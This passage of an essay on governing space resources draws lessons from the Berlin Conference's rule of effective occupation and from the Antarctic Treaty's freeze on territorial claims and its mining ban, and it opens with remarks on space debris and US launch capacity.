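The accidental version is Kessler syndrome, in which collisions create fragments that cause further collisions. Moorhouse thinks it would more likely than not happen within ten years if industry in space expanded very quickly, operators kept ignoring traffic and disposal rules, and nobody got much better at avoiding or removing debris. It would be terrible for satellites, which stay in the dangerous region for years. But a departing rocket passes through in minutes, so he expects even a fairly severe case to add very little to the cost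 of leaving Earth.

He is somewhat more worried about someone adding debris on purpose, particularly if they already have a self-sustaining base beyond Earth. But shielding might make a debris blockade very hard to maintain. Nobody could create one quickly or in secret either, so a ban looks fairly easy to monitor. In a discussion of *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, Moorhouse said he had started out thinking debris might be very important for the long-term future and now thought it was "much less of a big deal". He did not rule out a leader blocking launches in some other way.

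Davidson discussed the wider question with Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, in a November 2026 podcast episode summarised in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. They suggest that once Starship is flying, SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. This is a forecast of capacity, whereas the 80% figure measures mass actually launched. If every country used all its capacity to start industry in space, the United States would begin with 99 times as much as everyone else combined. By the lead formula, that equals a head start of between six and seven doublings, or more than six years at one doubling a year.

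A lead in rockets would matter less once factories in space could make what they needed, so the United States would have to turn its lead in rockets into a lead in space industry before then. Parrack and Davidson discuss several things that could help a first mover do this, including scarce orbital slots, earlier experience with robots in space, more chances to retry after failures, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. A country losing the industrial race on Earth might try to make up for it this way, and they consider whether the United States could do so if China pulled ahead.

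They also discuss whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" behind it and lock its rivals out. Rivals could fight back by attacking satellites or launch sites, and a nuclear power could reach any of those sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. The two researchers think even an unused capability could affect what China would accept in a wider agreement with the United States, whether or not a race in space ever begins.

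## The Berlin Conference and the rule of effective occupation

Rivals who cannot exclude one another may still agree on what counts as a claim. Fourteen states tried to reach such an agreement for the coast of Africa at a conference in Berlin, which the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hosted from November 1884 to February 1885. Several of them were already taking African territory, in what a *Times* columnist called the Scramble, and wanted to continue without fighting each other. People now associate the conference with effective occupation, the rule that a territorial claim counts only if the claimant exercises real authority in the territory.

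In space, the rule would stop a company from claiming the whole asteroid belt just by announcing it. But it would also give the company a reason to put machines on as many asteroids as it could before anyone else did.

### What the General Act required

The conference produced the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*, a treaty of 38 articles. Most of it concerns trade. It opened the Congo basin to merchants of every nation, banned monopolies and import duties there, and committed the powers to suppress the slave trade. Only Articles 34 and 35 deal with new claims to land.

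Article 34 required any power that took a new stretch of the African coast, or declared a protectorate over one, to notify the other signatories so that they could make their own claims. Article 35 required the signatories to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where they had agreed on it, freedom of trade and transit.

These duties were light. A power could take land before giving notice. The Act set no deadline for establishing authority, no penalty for failing to do so and no body to judge whether that authority was sufficient. The duties applied only to new occupations on the coast, but little of the coast remained unclaimed and most of the unclaimed land was in the interior.

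Britain also won an exception for protectorates, which appear in Article 34 but not in Article 35. In a protectorate, a local ruler nominally kept the country but gave a foreign power control over its foreign relations. *Between law and history* (Craven, 2015) describes the draft treaty that a British consul was using in the Niger delta. The rulers promised to make no agreements with other powers and to let British consuls judge cases involving British subjects, but the treaty did not mention sovereignty. Britain could therefore keep rivals out without paying for a government. The other powers objected to this practice, which was the main reason they had demanded that every occupation be effective. The British were unsure what they had acquired. Just before the conference, a senior Foreign Office official wrote that the government still had to decide how to interpret its own treaties.

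### Who drew the borders

Craven, a professor of international law, agrees with the historians who say that the General Act did not divide Africa, although many people believe that the delegates at Berlin did so. Sybil Crowe thought the Act's rules on occupation were practically empty, because they applied to coasts that the powers had nearly finished seizing. Thomas Pakenham argued that the Scramble caused the conference, not the reverse. European governments settled most of the borders later, in treaties between two or three of them at a time.

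However, some borders do date from the months of the conference. King Leopold II of Belgium's private association was collecting treaties with chiefs in the Congo, more than 450 by its own count. While the delegates were meeting, one government after another recognised the association, and it agreed frontiers with France and Portugal. It then signed up to the General Act and became the Congo Free State, with Leopold as its ruler.

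The conference also sped up the race it was supposed to regulate. Craven thinks the plan to hold one encouraged governments to extend their claims beforehand to strengthen their bargaining positions. Germany proclaimed protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon in July 1884, while Bismarck was still discussing the agenda with France. During the conference, a British explorer was making treaties for a trading company in what is now northern Nigeria, and the German colonialist Carl Peters was doing the same in East Africa. Proposing a conference on claims in space would probably have a similar effect, because a party that expects new rules has a reason to act before they apply.

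No African took part in the conference. The Sultan of Zanzibar was not invited, although all the important European states recognised his sovereignty. Africans could still follow the news, and in the week before the signing the *Lagos Observer* wrote that the world had perhaps "never witnessed a robbery on so large a scale", according to a historian cited by African Arguments (2024).

To take inhabited land by occupation, the powers had to treat it as terra nullius, land that nobody owned. Lawyers had mostly applied this idea to places that were uninhabited or uncultivated, but Craven says the proceedings at Berlin suggested that it could also cover land whose inhabitants had no sovereignty that Europeans recognised. If the chiefs had no sovereignty, though, it is hard to see what they were signing away in their treaties. The English lawyer John Westlake held that they had none to give, so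 their treaties could not create a title to territory. John Kasson, one of the American delegates, wanted to require the inhabitants' voluntary consent, but the Act contains no such condition.

Inside the Congo Free State, Leopold's government used the word "vacant" in a similar way. In 1891 it took ownership of all vacant land, along with the ivory and rubber on it, and a trader who bought either from local people risked a charge of handling stolen goods. In practice, land was vacant if it had no village or cultivated field, so vacant land included forests where people had always hunted and gathered.

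Craven traces this policy back to the conference's rules on trade. With no import duties and no monopolies, a colony in the Congo could hardly pay for itself, and he thinks the rules may have been meant to make colonies there pointless. But merchants could not reach the interior without a railway, police and courts, which someone had to pay for. Leopold first persuaded the other powers to allow a 10% import duty. When that did not raise enough, he relied on state ownership and on forced labour, which his agents imposed with notorious brutality. The agreement to keep the region open to everyone therefore led to a monopoly. Craven thinks Leopold's greed was only part of the cause, since any government would have faced the same costs.

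### Why the rule rewarded speed

If claims on paper were enough, the first government to make one could claim a whole continent with almost no effort. The rule of effective occupation limits this by requiring a government to control the territory it claims. Unfortunately, the rule also pushes every government that wants territory to take control of it early.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district will be worth 100 to its owner once a railway reaches it in twenty years, and that a garrison there costs 4 a year. A government with a secure claim on paper would send nobody until the railway was ready and keep the whole 100. But if a rival is interested and holding the title requires a garrison, the government has to send one now. In this small case of burning the commons, twenty years of soldiers cost 80, leaving a gain of only 20, and the people who live in the district come under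 foreign rule twenty years sooner.

European states controlled roughly a tenth of Africa around 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914, when Ethiopia and Liberia were the main exceptions. The General Act's two articles about the coast explain little of this expansion. Quinine, steamships and machine guns made conquest easier, and the rivalry began before the conference. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that powers often claimed land in the interior without showing that they had occupied it, though occupation did settle some boundary disputes. Governments seem to have used the principle of effective occupation wherever it helped them.

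Britain used the rule of effective occupation against Portugal. The Portuguese had held ports on both sides of southern Africa for centuries, and in 1886 they published a map claiming all the land between Angola and Mozambique, largely based on old explorations. Britain answered that it would not recognise claims to land where Portugal had too little control to keep order. Portugal responded by sending expeditions, and in late 1889 one of them fought local chiefs in the Shire valley, in what is now Malawi, where Scottish missionaries had settled and an acting British consul had just declared a protectorate. On 11 January 1890 Britain demanded that Portugal order its forces out that same day, and Portugal gave way because it could not fight the Royal Navy.

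The British ultimatum also covered Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe, where Britain had hardly any people. The British South Africa Company's settlers did not arrive in force until that September, so Britain was holding Portugal to a standard it did not yet meet itself. Britain also ignored Article 12 of the General Act, which required the signatories to try mediation before going to war over the free-trade zone. As written, the Act included the Shire valley in that zone.

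Eight years later, France won a race to the upper Nile but lost the territory. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand led fewer than 200 men across Africa from the Atlantic, raised the French flag at Fashoda in July 1898, and made a treaty with the local Shilluk king. Ten weeks after Marchand's arrival, Herbert Kitchener came up the river with gunboats and about 1,500 soldiers. He had just destroyed the army of the Mahdist state that ruled much of Sudan. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, denied that a secret expedition with a small escort could create any title to territory. The two commanders stayed polite and waited for instructions, and in November the French government ordered Marchand to leave.

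Marchand reached Fashoda first, so it belonged to France by the standard of first arrival. He lost it because his rival could bring more troops and his own force could not grow while he waited. A self-replicating probe left alone for a few decades could multiply, so a small first party would be much more dangerous in space than it was on the Nile.

### What courts made of the rule

In 1928 the Swiss jurist Max Huber arbitrated a dispute over Palmas, a small inhabited island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States claimed it as Spain's successor, on the grounds that Spanish sailors had discovered it. Huber held that discovery gives at most an incomplete title, which the discoverer must complete within a reasonable time by effective occupation. He awarded the island to the Netherlands, which had exercised authority there for some two centuries, mainly through agreements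 with local rulers. He added that the duty to notify other powers, which the Berlin signatories had accepted in 1885, applied only to Africa. The requirement of real authority applied much more widely, and Huber thought it had been gaining strength since the eighteenth century.

The standard was far lower for empty places. In 1931 Norway announced that it had occupied part of eastern Greenland, and Denmark took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice. In 1933 the court looked for an intention to act as sovereign and some actual exercise of authority. It noted that very little exercise of authority had often been enough in thinly populated or unsettled country, as long as no other state had a better claim. Denmark won largely on the evidence of laws, trading concessions and treaties that treated all of Greenland as Danish.

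A claimant therefore needs to exercise less control in places where there is little to control. States with claims in Antarctica could hope to benefit from this, and a lawyer might make the same argument for a machine on the Moon if space law let states claim territory. But such a low standard would bring back the problem of paper claims, because the first party to build a single station could claim a whole asteroid belt, nearly as much as it could have claimed by drawing a map.

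In a 1975 opinion, the International Court of Justice found that Western Sahara had not been *terra nullius* when Spain began colonising it in 1884, because its people had their own social and political organisation. The court also found that states of the period had usually acquired such places through agreements with local rulers. In a separate opinion, as Craven recalls, Judge Hardy Dillard pointed out that "you do not protect a *terra nullius*". The court's opinion came ninety years after the Berlin Conference, when nearly all of Africa was already independent, and it did not return any land.

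Independence did not remove the borders either. In 1964 the members of the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the frontiers they had inherited, with only Somalia and Morocco refusing. African leaders feared that redrawing the frontiers would threaten their own positions, and the departing Europeans wanted to keep their business deals. In 1986 judges at the International Court of Justice went further while settling a border between Burkina Faso and Mali. They held that inherited legal title outweighs the other side's administration of the land, so effective control could no longer override the claims it had, in many cases, helped to create.

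### Groups on both sides of a line

The American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016) quotes Salisbury's 1890 joke about the quality of the borders: "we have been giving away mountains and rivers and lakes to each other". He added that the only hindrance was not knowing where they were.

The economists Michalopoulos and Papaioannou studied how the division of Africa affected its people in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, a 2011 working paper that they revised and published in 2016. They laid modern borders over a map of the homelands of 825 ethnic groups at about the time of colonisation. They counted a group as split if at least a tenth of its homeland was across a border from the rest, which gave 229 split groups, or 28%. They then counted 64,650 violent political events between 1997 and 2013 and compared the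 homelands of split and unsplit groups within the same country.

The comparison is fair only if the borders did not tend to cut through places already prone to violence. To check this, the economists compared the homelands of split groups with those of other groups on farmland, malaria, minerals, earlier wars, the slave trade and old kingdoms, among other things. The homelands of split groups were larger and somewhat more likely to contain a lake, but otherwise they looked much the same. This fits the historical evidence that the people who drew the borders knew little about the places they were dividing.

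The homelands of split groups had about 57% more violent events (the paper's introduction gives about 40%), after adjustments for size, population, location and natural resources. The chance of any conflict was 7 to 8 percentage points higher. Split groups also faced more political discrimination, and armies from neighbouring countries intervened in their homelands more often. In surveys of more than 85,000 households, members of split groups had less schooling and fewer assets than other people in the same country.

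The Casamance region of Senegal shows how this can happen. The Diola people live there and across the border in Guinea-Bissau, and Gambia separates the region from the Senegalese capital. Senegal's government accused Guinea-Bissau's army and Yahya Jammeh, a Diola who was then president of Gambia, of arming and sheltering a separatist movement founded in Casamance in 1982. Two homelands in the region have about 6% of Senegal's people but had 239 of the country's 565 recorded events.

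*Redemption through Rebellion* (2019) supports the main finding with separate data on borders since 1886. Groups that borders had divided more, or that had lost an earlier unity, faced a higher risk of civil conflict. But *Borderline Disorder*, by Depetris-Chauvin and Özak, finds that conflicts other than civil wars cluster near the old boundaries between ethnic groups, many of which existed before the Europeans came, so colonial borders are not the only ones that matter. Any set of borders would also have split some of the 825 groups, and nobody knows how many fewer a slower and better-informed process would have split. The evidence is strongest on how long the effects last. Diplomats spent a few weeks or months on many of these borders, which were still linked to deadly conflict more than a century later.

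### Whether the rule kept the peace

The delegates' main aim was to avoid a war among themselves, and by that measure the conference looks much better. No two western European powers went to war over African land between 1885 and 1914, although they divided most of the continent in that time. Two signatories of the General Act did fight over African land in 1911–12, when Italy took Libya from the Ottoman Empire. Someone who mainly fears a war over the Solar System might find this record encouraging.

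It is less clear that effective occupation deserves the credit. The rule gave rivals a reason to send armed men to the same place, which is how French and British officers ended up facing each other at Fashoda. Both crises ended peacefully because the weaker side gave way. The Act made neutrality optional in the Congo basin, and only the Congo Free State adopted it. According to Crowe, Germany violated that neutrality in 1914.

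The mineral-rich province of Katanga is better evidence that an agreement can prevent conflict. Before he had any real control there, Leopold included it on his map of the Congo, which other governments recognised in 1885. British imperialists later wanted it badly. As Michalopoulos and Papaioannou recount, drawing on the historian H. L. Wesseling, the British Foreign Office told them that it had recognised Leopold's map and would stick to it. The peace held because both sides had accepted a border that existed only on paper, which is the kind of claim that effective occupation was supposed to discourage.

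The peace was only among the claimants, and a count of wars between European states would leave out the battle of Omdurman. There, two weeks before Kitchener reached Fashoda, his army killed more than 10,000 Mahdist soldiers and lost about 50 of its own.

Africa was inhabited, and as far as anyone knows, the asteroids and nearby stars are not. The worst wrongs of the Scramble were done to people already living in Africa, so they have no direct counterpart in an empty star system. A border between two lifeless asteroids could not split a people in half, at least until someone settled them. A negotiation over space would instead leave out people whose governments had no rockets, and everyone born later. They would lose a share of something nobody had yet used, which is a real loss but different from losing a home.

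Emptiness would make a hasty division of the galaxy worse in one respect, because there would be no earlier inhabitants to demand it back. Colonial rule over most of Africa lasted less than a century, largely because the people living under it organised, argued and fought to end it.

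## The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims

Antarctica has never had native inhabitants, but by the 1950s governments were competing for it much as they had competed for territory in the Scramble. They planted flags, built huts and disputed each other's titles. In 1959 twelve of them agreed on a claim freeze, which neither recognises nor denies existing claims and bars new ones while it lasts. The freeze has held for more than sixty years and is probably the best available evidence that rivals can put off dividing a place, although so far none of them has had much to gain by breaking it.

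### Seven claims and two reserved rights

Britain made the first Antarctic claim in 1908, followed by New Zealand in 1923, France in 1924, Australia in 1933, Norway in 1939, Chile in 1940 and Argentina in 1943. These dates come from *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a chapter of a 1989 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Britain and France based their claims on discovery, Norway on the work of its whaling captains, and Argentina on a weather station it had run on Laurie Island since 1904. Several southern countries also cited their proximity to Antarctica. Every claim except Norway's was a wedge that narrowed to a point at the South Pole.

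The British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, which reaches towards South America. Britain proposed four times between 1947 and 1954 that the World Court decide the matter, according to a reference article from EBSCO, but Argentina and Chile opposed this. In 1952 the Argentine navy fired over the heads of a British party setting up a weather station at Hope Bay. Nobody has ever claimed the large sector of West Antarctica between 90° and 150° west.

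The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims in Antarctica and recognised none, but both reserved the right to take part in any division of it. The United States had sent large expeditions, including one in 1946–47 with 13 ships and 4,700 servicemen. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the country had a basis for claiming 80% of Antarctica, including land inside all seven existing claims. The Soviet case rested on a single voyage of 1819–21 until the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month research programme that began in July 1957. A dozen countries set up 50 stations in Antarctica for the programme. Some of the Soviet stations were in Australia's sector, and the Soviets seemed to be staying there.

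A draft American policy of May 1957, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*, shows how close Antarctica came to a rush of claims. Its drafters thought the question was "not whether to assert a claim but when", and suggested 1 January 1959 because an earlier claim might spoil the scientific cooperation. But if the Soviet Union claimed first, or the United Nations looked likely to act, the United States was to announce its claims immediately. The drafters also knew that an American claim might provoke a Soviet one. So each superpower had a reason to wait only as long as it expected the other to wait.

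In 1948 the United States suggested that it and the seven claimants pool their rights in a joint administration, but the claimants did not agree. Argentina and Chile in particular were unlikely to give up sovereignty, even to friendly countries. *A 'sort' of self-denial*, a history of American policy in the 1950s, argues that many officials thought a formal claim was the more important goal. Unable to make one, they "finally chose to formalize their policy-making paralysis" by proposing a treaty that would keep everything as it was.

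### Article IV, clause by clause

Twelve governments signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961. It covers the area south of latitude 60°S. The freeze is in Article IV, which takes up less than a page of the United Nations' published text, *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961).

The first paragraph of Article IV lists three things that signing the treaty does not do. Under clause (a), no party renounces a right or claim that it has already asserted. The seven claimants needed this, since no Argentine or Australian government could have defended giving up a million square kilometres or more to its public. Under clause (b), no party gives up or weakens any *basis* for a claim that it may have. This protected the United States and the Soviet Union, which had explored extensively without making claims. Clause (c) leaves each party free to recognise or reject any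 other country's claim. Argentina could continue to deny Britain's title, and countries such as Japan, which recognises no claims according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, could continue to recognise none.

Under the second paragraph, nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can serve as a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

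Article IV also prevents activities in Antarctica from being used as a basis for denying a claim. Under the rule of effective occupation, each winter that Soviet scientists spent at their stations in Australia's sector would have strengthened the Soviet Union's legal position, and Australia would have had to protest or build stations of its own to keep its title from weakening. Under Article IV, the Soviet stations don't strengthen a Soviet claim or weaken Australia's. Australia can therefore tolerate them, and could even close its own stations without losing any legal ground.

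An invented example shows why the freeze was worth agreeing to. Suppose a sector has a one in ten chance of being worth 1,000 in fifty years, and two rivals would each have to spend 1 a year to keep their claims alive. Over the fifty years they would spend 100 between them, as much as the sector is worth on average. If they freeze their claims, they can spend nothing and each keeps the same chance of getting the sector, without having to agree on who would win.

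The freeze left the territorial claims unresolved, which is why every party could accept it. Claimants still print maps showing their sectors. The American delegates had instructions to push for compulsory jurisdiction by the International Court of Justice, which might have required a judge to decide who owned what. But under Article XI, a dispute goes to the court only if every party to it consents.

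### Soldiers and inspectors

A government that expects a rival to seize territory will want to fortify its own, despite any legal agreement. Article I therefore bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but allows soldiers and military equipment to support research. Article V bans nuclear explosions.

Article VII lets each government with a vote appoint observers to check compliance with the treaty. The observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect all stations, as well as ships and aircraft where they load and unload. They may also inspect from the air. Governments must give advance notice of their expeditions and of any military personnel they send.

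This degree of openness was remarkable for 1959, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections of their own territory. The freeze helped make this openness possible. If the treaty had recognised national territory, inspectors would have needed the owner's permission, and asking for it would have acknowledged ownership. Article VIII removes a similar difficulty by making inspectors and exchanged scientists answerable only to their own governments. A British inspector who breaks a rule at an Argentine station cannot be tried in an Argentine court, so nobody has to decide whether the station is on Argentine soil.

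The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for its delegates in October 1959, made peaceful use, inspection and the freeze conditions of American participation. The negotiators were trying to include every country that could spoil the agreement, and the paper says the United States should not sign unless the seven claimants and the Soviet Union also did. Countries with "a merely political interest" were not to be able to join later.

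### A mining agreement that nobody ratified

The treaty does not mention minerals. In 1959 nobody urgently wanted to mine there, and the negotiators knew that a wider agreement would be harder to reach. The American draft of 1957 had described Antarctica as having "little or no present economic value", while allowing that new knowledge or technology might change this.

By 1969 companies were asking about prospecting. The treaty's voting members, called consultative parties, feared that drilling without agreed rules would restart the old quarrel over ownership. An oil company needs a government to license it and collect royalties, and in most of Antarctica at least two governments would disagree about which one had that right. The consultative parties adopted a moratorium and decided in 1981 to negotiate a permanent system. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they chose that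 time partly because they expected to agree much more easily before anyone made a major discovery. Once the talks had begun, the United Nations' growing interest pushed them to finish, because they wanted to keep it out of Antarctic affairs.

The Antarctic Treaty parties adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in Wellington in June 1988. It would have kept every area closed to mining until a commission agreed by consensus to open it. Nineteen states signed the convention and none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

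All seven claimants had to ratify the convention before it could take effect. Five had signed by May 1989, when The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates `Wilderness' Status for Antarctica* reported that Australia would not sign. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, had also expressed doubts. Two ships had recently spilled oil in polar regions, the *Bahía Paraíso* off the Antarctic Peninsula in January and the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in March. In *Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (1989), Bob Hawke's Australian government conceded that the convention was much better than no rules, but it wanted a ban on all mining, which it expected to be hard to get.

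The consultative parties adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection, usually called the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October 1991, after only four negotiating sessions in just under a year. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

A few governments rejected a cautious compromise and got a stricter agreement, partly because the moratorium stayed in place while they argued. If the default had been free entry, blocking the convention would have let companies start drilling, and Australia's refusal would have been much riskier.

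### What can change in 2048

The mining ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. CleanTechnica's *Antarctic Treaty Protocol On Environmental Protection Bans Fossil Fuel & Mineral Exploitation* (2018) makes this mistake in its headline. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception, and the consultative parties warned against it in a 2023 declaration from Helsinki, as reported in Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*. The year 2048 matters because of the amendment procedure in Article 25, which appears in full on the Biodiversity Center of Japan's page *The Antarctic Treaty*.

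Today the consultative parties can change the ban only unanimously. From January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, any one of them may call a conference to review it. The conference could adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties that included three quarters (at least 20) of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. To take effect, the amendment would then need ratification by three quarters of the current consultative parties, including all 26 of the 1991 states.

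There are now 29 consultative parties, so ratification by the 26 already satisfies the three-quarters rule. The main change to the amendment process in 2048 is therefore that the three newest members, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia, lose their vetoes, while the United States, Russia, China, Australia and the other older members keep theirs. Any amendment to the ban must also come with binding rules for mining that protect everyone's position under Article IV. The parties would therefore have to agree on something like the 1988 convention, which they have already failed to do once.

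Parties can still leave the Protocol, however. If a review conference adopts an amendment to the mining ban and the amendment has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. The United States insisted on this exit, which was missing from an April 1991 draft. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024) reports that the George H. W. Bush administration admitted at a congressional hearing in 1992 that it had refused to sign a ban it could never escape.

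A single government could not use this exit alone. At least 19 of the other 1991 states would have to vote for an amendment, some state would then have to block its ratification, and the government could not leave before 2053. Even then, it would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty, with the freeze and the inspections, unless it withdrew from that too. The clause could matter a lot if most governments came to favour mining while a few still opposed it.

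### Cold, ice and the price of oil

In *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, a 2026 CSIS analysis, William Muntean argues that nature has done more than the law to prevent mining there. Ice up to three miles thick covers more than 98% of the land. Winds can rise past 100 miles an hour with little warning, icebergs threaten anything at sea, and there are no commercial ports, airports or hospitals. He cites a geologist's 2018 estimate that oil would have to sell for more than $200 a barrel to make drilling worthwhile. The record price when Muntean wrote was about $150, set in 2008.

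The treaty makes mining in Antarctica, already a bad investment, even worse. A company that found a deposit could not keep others away from it, because nobody has recognised title to the land. It also could not keep its methods secret from competitors, because inspectors can go anywhere.

Nobody has really tested the mining ban, because no country has tried to extract anything. In 2020 a Russian firm announced that it had found potential hydrocarbon resources of more than 500 billion barrels in the Southern Ocean, and British parliamentarians discussed the finding at hearings in 2024. The announcement shows how hard it can be to separate research from prospecting. A ship that maps rock layers for geologists collects the same data an oil company would want, but collecting it is legal only for science.

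### Where the competition continued

Under the freeze, being in Antarctica no longer helped a country claim territory, but governments still had reasons to go, including one in the treaty itself. Under Article IX, a country that joins later gets a vote only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity there", such as by setting up a station or sending an expedition.

Several newcomers to the treaty opened stations to qualify for a vote. China opened its first in February 1985 and became a consultative party, with a vote, that October. Uruguay, which had opened its first station a few weeks before China's, got a vote at the same meeting. Both chose King George Island, near the tip of the peninsula, where eight countries now run year-round stations. The island is relatively easy to reach, which is an advantage if a country mainly wants a presence in Antarctica.

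Countries also use stations to maintain old claims. In 1957 the American drafters wrote that preserving their country's rights would require activity in Antarctica "for a long time to come", and the United States has ever since occupied a station at the South Pole, where six of the seven claims meet. Argentina built a base at Hope Bay, the scene of the 1952 shooting, and in late 1977 flew a pregnant woman there. Her son, born in January 1978, was the first person known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. Under Article IV his birth does not strengthen Argentina's claim, but his government apparently thought it might matter one day, if the treaty collapsed or judges took a different view.

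The question of who owns Antarctica has come up again over the seabed. The law of the sea gives coastal states rights over the continental shelf, but to set its outer limit beyond 200 nautical miles they have to submit evidence to an international commission. Article IV leaves open whether Antarctica has any coastal states. Australia submitted data for the seabed off its sector in 2004 but asked the commission not to consider it yet, and Norway later did the same. Britain, France and New Zealand said they might submit theirs later. Argentina filed a full claim in 2009, and Chile filed one in 2022. The commission declined to consider the Antarctic part of Argentina's. Critics say these are new claims, which the treaty forbids. The claimants reply that a shelf comes automatically with the land, so they are only describing what they already had.

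Norway has used a similar argument on land. It had never fixed the southern edge of its 1939 claim, and in 2015 its government said it would not object to interpreting the claim as extending to the South Pole. CleanTechnica treated this as disregard for the freeze. Whether the statement enlarged the claim depends on how far the claim extended in 1939, which nobody has the authority to decide.

Fishing is the clearest case of an ordinary race, because the treaty does not affect rights on the high seas. A separate convention of 1980 set up a commission to manage marine life in the Southern Ocean, which also decides by consensus. It limits the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, but does not divide the limit among countries, so each vessel has a reason to catch as much as it can before the fleet reaches it. Another rule spread the catch over several areas until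 2024, when the members failed to renew it. In the following season the fleet reached the limit of 620,000 tonnes by the start of August 2025 and had to stop early for the first time. The commission created a very large marine reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016, but China and Russia have since blocked proposals for others.

Requiring consensus has opposite effects on land and at sea. Mining is banned until everyone agrees to allow it, so a veto keeps the land protected, but a veto at sea lets fleets keep fishing because fishing is allowed until everyone agrees to restrict it.

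### Who gets a vote in 2026

The treaty has 58 parties, of which 29 have votes: the 12 original signatories and 17 that qualified later, most recently Czechia in 2014. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, explains why admission has stopped. An applicant must show substantial research and be bound by the Madrid Protocol, and then every party that already has a vote must accept it.

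Belarus applied for consultative status in 2019 and Canada in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with Belarusian support, Ukraine, which has a vote, seemed very unlikely to admit Belarus. Russia and China then questioned whether Canada did enough research. The two applications were formally separate, but opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely. The final report of the 2024 meeting gave "current political circumstances" as a reason for the failure to agree on Belarus. Ferrada says the official record had never shown the geopolitics so clearly.

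Neither Canada's nor Belarus's application succeeded at the 2025 meeting in Milan. At the next meeting, in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026, the parties also discussed Türkiye's application, and the Japanese hosts asked everyone to judge each case on its merits. Russia objected that Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure or fully developed national programme. Others doubted that Belarus's research was visible enough or involved enough cooperation with anyone but Russia. None of the three applications was approved. They will probably come back in 2027, along with one from Colombia that procedural problems had delayed.

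Other signs are mixed. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition's *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026) called the pace of decisions "dangerously slow" given what scientists were reporting. A 2026 commentary in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that major powers are losing interest, based on how many working papers proposing decisions they submit. The United States submitted four in 2024, none in 2025 and four in 2026, while Australia submitted five, two and five. Those figures look more like one bad year than a decline. Russia's submissions did fall steadily, from three to two to one. The commentary also cites a Spanish proposal for a station run jointly by the treaty parties as a sign of how little they now attempt.

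None of this has weakened the freeze. Disputes over who may vote do not affect Article IV, and because any change to the system requires consensus, its most important rules can stay in place even when the parties agree on almost nothing.

### Whether the freeze would work in space

People have compared Antarctica with space for as long as the treaty has existed. The lawyers Philip Jessup and Howard Taubenfeld published *Controls for Outer Space and the Antarctic Analogy* in 1959. In September 1960 President Eisenhower asked the United Nations General Assembly to extend to space the principle that had closed Antarctica to military preparations, and to agree that no state could claim a celestial body. Space law later prohibited national appropriation, so space has no recognised national claims to freeze. A treaty meant to protect the long reflection would instead have to postpone the taking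 and use of resources.

The most useful lesson is probably that agreement is easier before any party is clearly ahead. In 1959 the parties did not know what Antarctica was worth, and in 1981 they still thought it would be easier to agree before anyone found a large deposit. Space differs in that anyone can calculate the Sun's output and see that it is enormously valuable, but no one can collect much of it yet, and nobody knows who will be first. A government that is unsure whether it would win has something to gain from keeping its options open, as the United States did when it gave up the chance to claim 80% of a continent. Once one party is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from agreeing.

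Article IV also shows how to write such an agreement. No government had to concede that it had no rights or agree with the others on how the dispute should end. Governments that disagree about whether humanity should ever settle other galaxies could likewise sign a text that leaves the question open.

The number of parties is more of a problem. Twelve governments negotiated the treaty, and the Americans thought only nine of them, including their own, were essential. Every serious Antarctic expedition needed a state's backing. If launch costs keep falling, companies and small states might also be able to spoil an agreement about space, and a single holdout could matter more than any outsider has in Antarctica.

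Inspection would be easier for large projects, since telescopes can watch much of the Solar System and a large swarm of collectors would be impossible to hide. The early stages would be harder to identify, because a machine that mines an asteroid for research or fuel might look much like one that is about to build copies of itself. The Russian survey ship raised the same ambiguity with less at stake. Inspections around other stars would happen years or centuries late.

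The biggest difference between Antarctica and space is how much a country could gain by cheating. The freeze works by denying legal credit for presence, and presence alone is worth little in Antarctica. About 5,000 people live there at the height of summer and 1,500 in winter, all dependent on supplies from elsewhere. If a government built ten illegal bases, they would be expensive and bring it little advantage, and its rivals could take years to respond without the situation changing much. Cold and distance have always deterred violations of the treaty, but they would not deter a self-sustaining industry in space, which would have free sunlight and need no supply ships.

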